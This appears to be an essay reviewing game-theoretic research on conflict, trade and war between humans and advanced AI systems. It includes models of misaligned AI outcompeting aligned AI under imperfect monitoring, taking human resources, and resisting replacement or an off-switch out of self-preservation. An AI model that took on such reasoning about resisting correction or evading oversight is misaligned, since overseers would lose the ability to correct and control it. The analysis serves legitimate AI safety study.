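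The main objection is that supporting people would take few resources. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises the possibility that very rapid growth could largely remove scarcity as a cause of conflict. Mohseni accepts that growth makes people easy to satisfy, but points out that an indifferent AI would still have no reason to satisfy them. He also accepts that people lose nothing if the AI can get all it wants without taking what they have. If it can't, it could harm them without attacking, by outbidding them for land and energy. Most of the horses and mules in the United States similarly disappeared without being attacked, after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

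### How rivalry changes the bargain

Most of Mohseni's results treat AI as a single party. If several systems compete for human help, they will raise the share they offer people until the winner gains nothing from that help. If human cooperation adds 20 per cent to a system's output, competition could raise people's share to 20 per cent, twice what they need in the earlier example. If it adds only 5 per cent, their share will not rise above 5 per cent, however many systems bid.

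People also compete with each other, so an AI system that can get the same help from any of several groups can play them off against each other and offer very little in return. Only a group that controls something irreplaceable, such as the most advanced chip factories, keeps its bargaining power. Everyone else would depend on how that group treated them.

A war might make human help more valuable than Mohseni's model suggests. Suppose two systems are equally strong, and the side that people join gains 5 per cent more resources for the fight. By the conflict formula that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention, with m at 5, that side's chance of winning rises to 56 per cent and its enemy's falls to 44. Having people as allies rather than enemies therefore raises a system's chance of winning by 12 percentage points, so a system that values each unit of resources equally might promise people up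 to 12 per cent of the prize. With m at 1, the difference is only about two points. In both cases, people would have to trust the winner to keep its promise after it no longer needed them, which is the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell describe.

Rivalry also gives each system a reason to take people's resources. If two systems each hold 45 per cent of the world's resources and people hold the other 10, a system that takes the human share has 55 per cent against its rival's 45. With m at 5, its chance of winning a war rises from 50 to 73 per cent. A system that would otherwise have left people alone might therefore take what they have before its rival does. This is probably the strongest reason to expect a struggle over resources to harm people, because it doesn't require either system to be hostile to them or to have an insatiable goal.

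Competition could lead misaligned systems to replace aligned ones even without a war. Mohseni considers a population in which aligned systems leave people a share of their resources, misaligned ones keep everything, and each type grows in proportion to what it keeps. Suppose aligned systems leave people 10 per cent. If monitors catch a fifth of misaligned systems and take 60 per cent of their resources, the average penalty is 12 per cent and misaligned systems die out. If the monitors take only 40 per cent, the average penalty is 8 per cent and misaligned systems take over.

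If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, some will be misaligned, and the monitors will catch fewer offenders as misalignment spreads. With a penalty that starts at 12 per cent, misaligned systems take over once they make up more than about 17 per cent of the population. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment, 90 per cent are misaligned from the start. Even if every aligned monitor worked perfectly and offenders lost everything, the average penalty would be only 10 per cent, so the aligned systems could at best keep their share from shrinking.

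Aligned systems may also leave it to each other to protect people. Each one benefits if people do well, no matter which system gives up resources to help them, so each would rather another system did it. Mohseni concludes that a single well-aligned system isn't enough. This is a serious problem for the hope that a few aligned systems could protect people, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that systems grow by keeping resources. If people still decided which systems got new chips, they could favour the aligned ones.

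### Whether trade and law would be cheaper than conquest

Some writers expect AI systems to prefer peace with people for selfish reasons. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) proposes giving legal freedoms to AI systems, including systems that don't share human values, because a system that could pursue its goals openly and lawfully would have less reason to deceive people or escape. According to Mohseni's summary, Barnett also argues that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them.

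Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, work out how such a peace might start. They begin with the present law, under which AI systems are property. If a company owns a system whose goals overlap with its own by 40 per cent, it will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The system can foresee this and has reason to resist. It can also foresee that the police and the government would side with its owner, so it may treat all of humanity as a threat. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs, with the AI's before the colon:

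| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 : 1,000 | 5,000 : 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0 : 5,000 | 3,000 : 3,000 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. A contract not to fight wouldn't help, because the winner could destroy the court that was supposed to enforce it.

Courts could enforce small contracts, however. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time, and either side could sue if the other didn't deliver. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a surprise attack, so peaceful trade becomes the best outcome for both.

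People might have something to sell even if AI were better at everything. Suppose an AI can produce either 100 units of research or 10 repairs to its servers in an hour, while a person can make one repair. The AI gives up 10 units of research for each repair it makes, so it gains by hiring a person for less than that. But if the AI could use the energy that keeps the person alive for that hour to produce 20 units of research, it would do better without the person. Salib and Goldstein accept this exception but reply that a more powerful AI might end the energy shortage, for example by building fusion reactors.

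Salib and Goldstein's model also assumes that trade continues for a long time. If each trade were worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, the total value of trade could never exceed 3,000, and a surprise attack would always be worth more. A 0.1 per cent chance of war after each trade has the same effect on the average total. They leave out such discounting and expect that it would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but at these rates no number of trades would be enough.

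Trust would matter even if trade lasted, because mutual attack would remain a stable outcome. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 in total to each side, each should choose it only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, the threshold falls to about 17 per cent. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AIs rights would help by showing that people intend to cooperate.

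Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict, and research showing less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded. But each side in these cases needed the other more than a superintelligence would need people. Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal for AI rights to moderately powerful systems for a similar reason. They concede that rights would make no difference to an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself and had nothing to gain from trade.

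Mohseni objects that rights protect people only while trade is worth more to the AI than breaking the law. Once it isn't, somebody has to enforce the law against the AI. If the enforcer is another AI, people depend on that system's concern for them, so they still have to solve the alignment problem for the enforcer.

Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as a single player. They suggest that copies of the first human-level system might act as one, and that this system might discourage investment in others. At the end of 2026, several companies have systems near the frontier, which is hard to reconcile with the second suggestion.

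Several rival AI systems would have more reason to maintain a legal order than a single system would, because each would need protection from the others. Today's strongest system will probably be obsolete soon, so it would benefit from a rule against the strong robbing the weak. People might benefit from the same rule, but the systems could also agree on a law that protected only themselves, much as they might form an alliance against humans.

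With more systems, there are also more ways for a war to start. Suppose there are ten systems, and each has a 1 per cent chance of starting a war in any year. If these chances are independent, peace has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting ten years. An arms race could also use up all the energy from new fusion reactors. People would then be competing for energy with systems that never had enough, and Salib and Goldstein expect trade to fail in that case.

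### Why peace between humans and AI may be hard to keep

Goldstein also co-wrote the argument that many systems are safer than one, but is less hopeful about peace in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which argues that the usual causes of war would be unusually strong between people and AI. The analysis covers AI systems with roughly human-level power and excludes far stronger ones, because models of war don't apply when one side can win with almost no effort or losses, just as they don't apply to a person stepping on an ant-hill. In a takeoff lasting days, the analysis would apply only very briefly.

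People and AI might disagree badly about who would win. A benchmark score doesn't translate into a chance of victory, and humans and AI have never fought a war. Germs and nerve gas don't harm computers, so past wars are a poor guide. Goldstein also expects some leaders to assume that AI will always obey, so they would consider victory certain and see no reason to negotiate.

AI is also likely to grow stronger quickly, which would create a commitment problem. Some of the most important disputes would be about power itself. People might demand an off-switch, or the AI might demand the right to improve itself, and either concession would weaken the side that made it. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, since even a limited right to self-improvement would shift some power to the AI.

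With several AI systems, each side has many more balances of power to judge, because people and five rival systems form fifteen pairs instead of the single pair formed by people and one AI. A sudden advance by any system could upset several of these balances at once. People might also attack a system that was no threat to them because they feared it would soon merge with one that was.

Both sides may have trouble limiting a war once it has started. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies limit wars by recognising obvious stopping points, such as a coastline or a ban on a type of weapon. China and the United States, for instance, kept their fighting in the 1950s to Korea. AI systems may have no cities, civilians or borders, so people would have nothing comparable to spare in return for AI systems sparing human ones.

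Goldstein illustrates the problem with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. A side that fights without limits against a restrained enemy gets 0.3, and the enemy gets nothing. Each side should limit the war only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Without an obvious place to stop, neither side has much reason to think so.

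Rival AI systems might find it easier to agree on limits with each other, since they have similar things to lose. For example, they might agree to spare each other's backup copies but still treat power stations as legitimate targets. Both systems could survive a war fought within those limits, but it could be disastrous for the people who depended on the electricity.

Goldstein proposes measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, and letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions. Another proposal is to give AI systems their own territory, so that both sides have a border to respect. That might help people and a single AI limit a war. But if several systems were competing, each system's rivals would know where to attack it, so it would have good reason to keep copies outside its territory, including in human cities.
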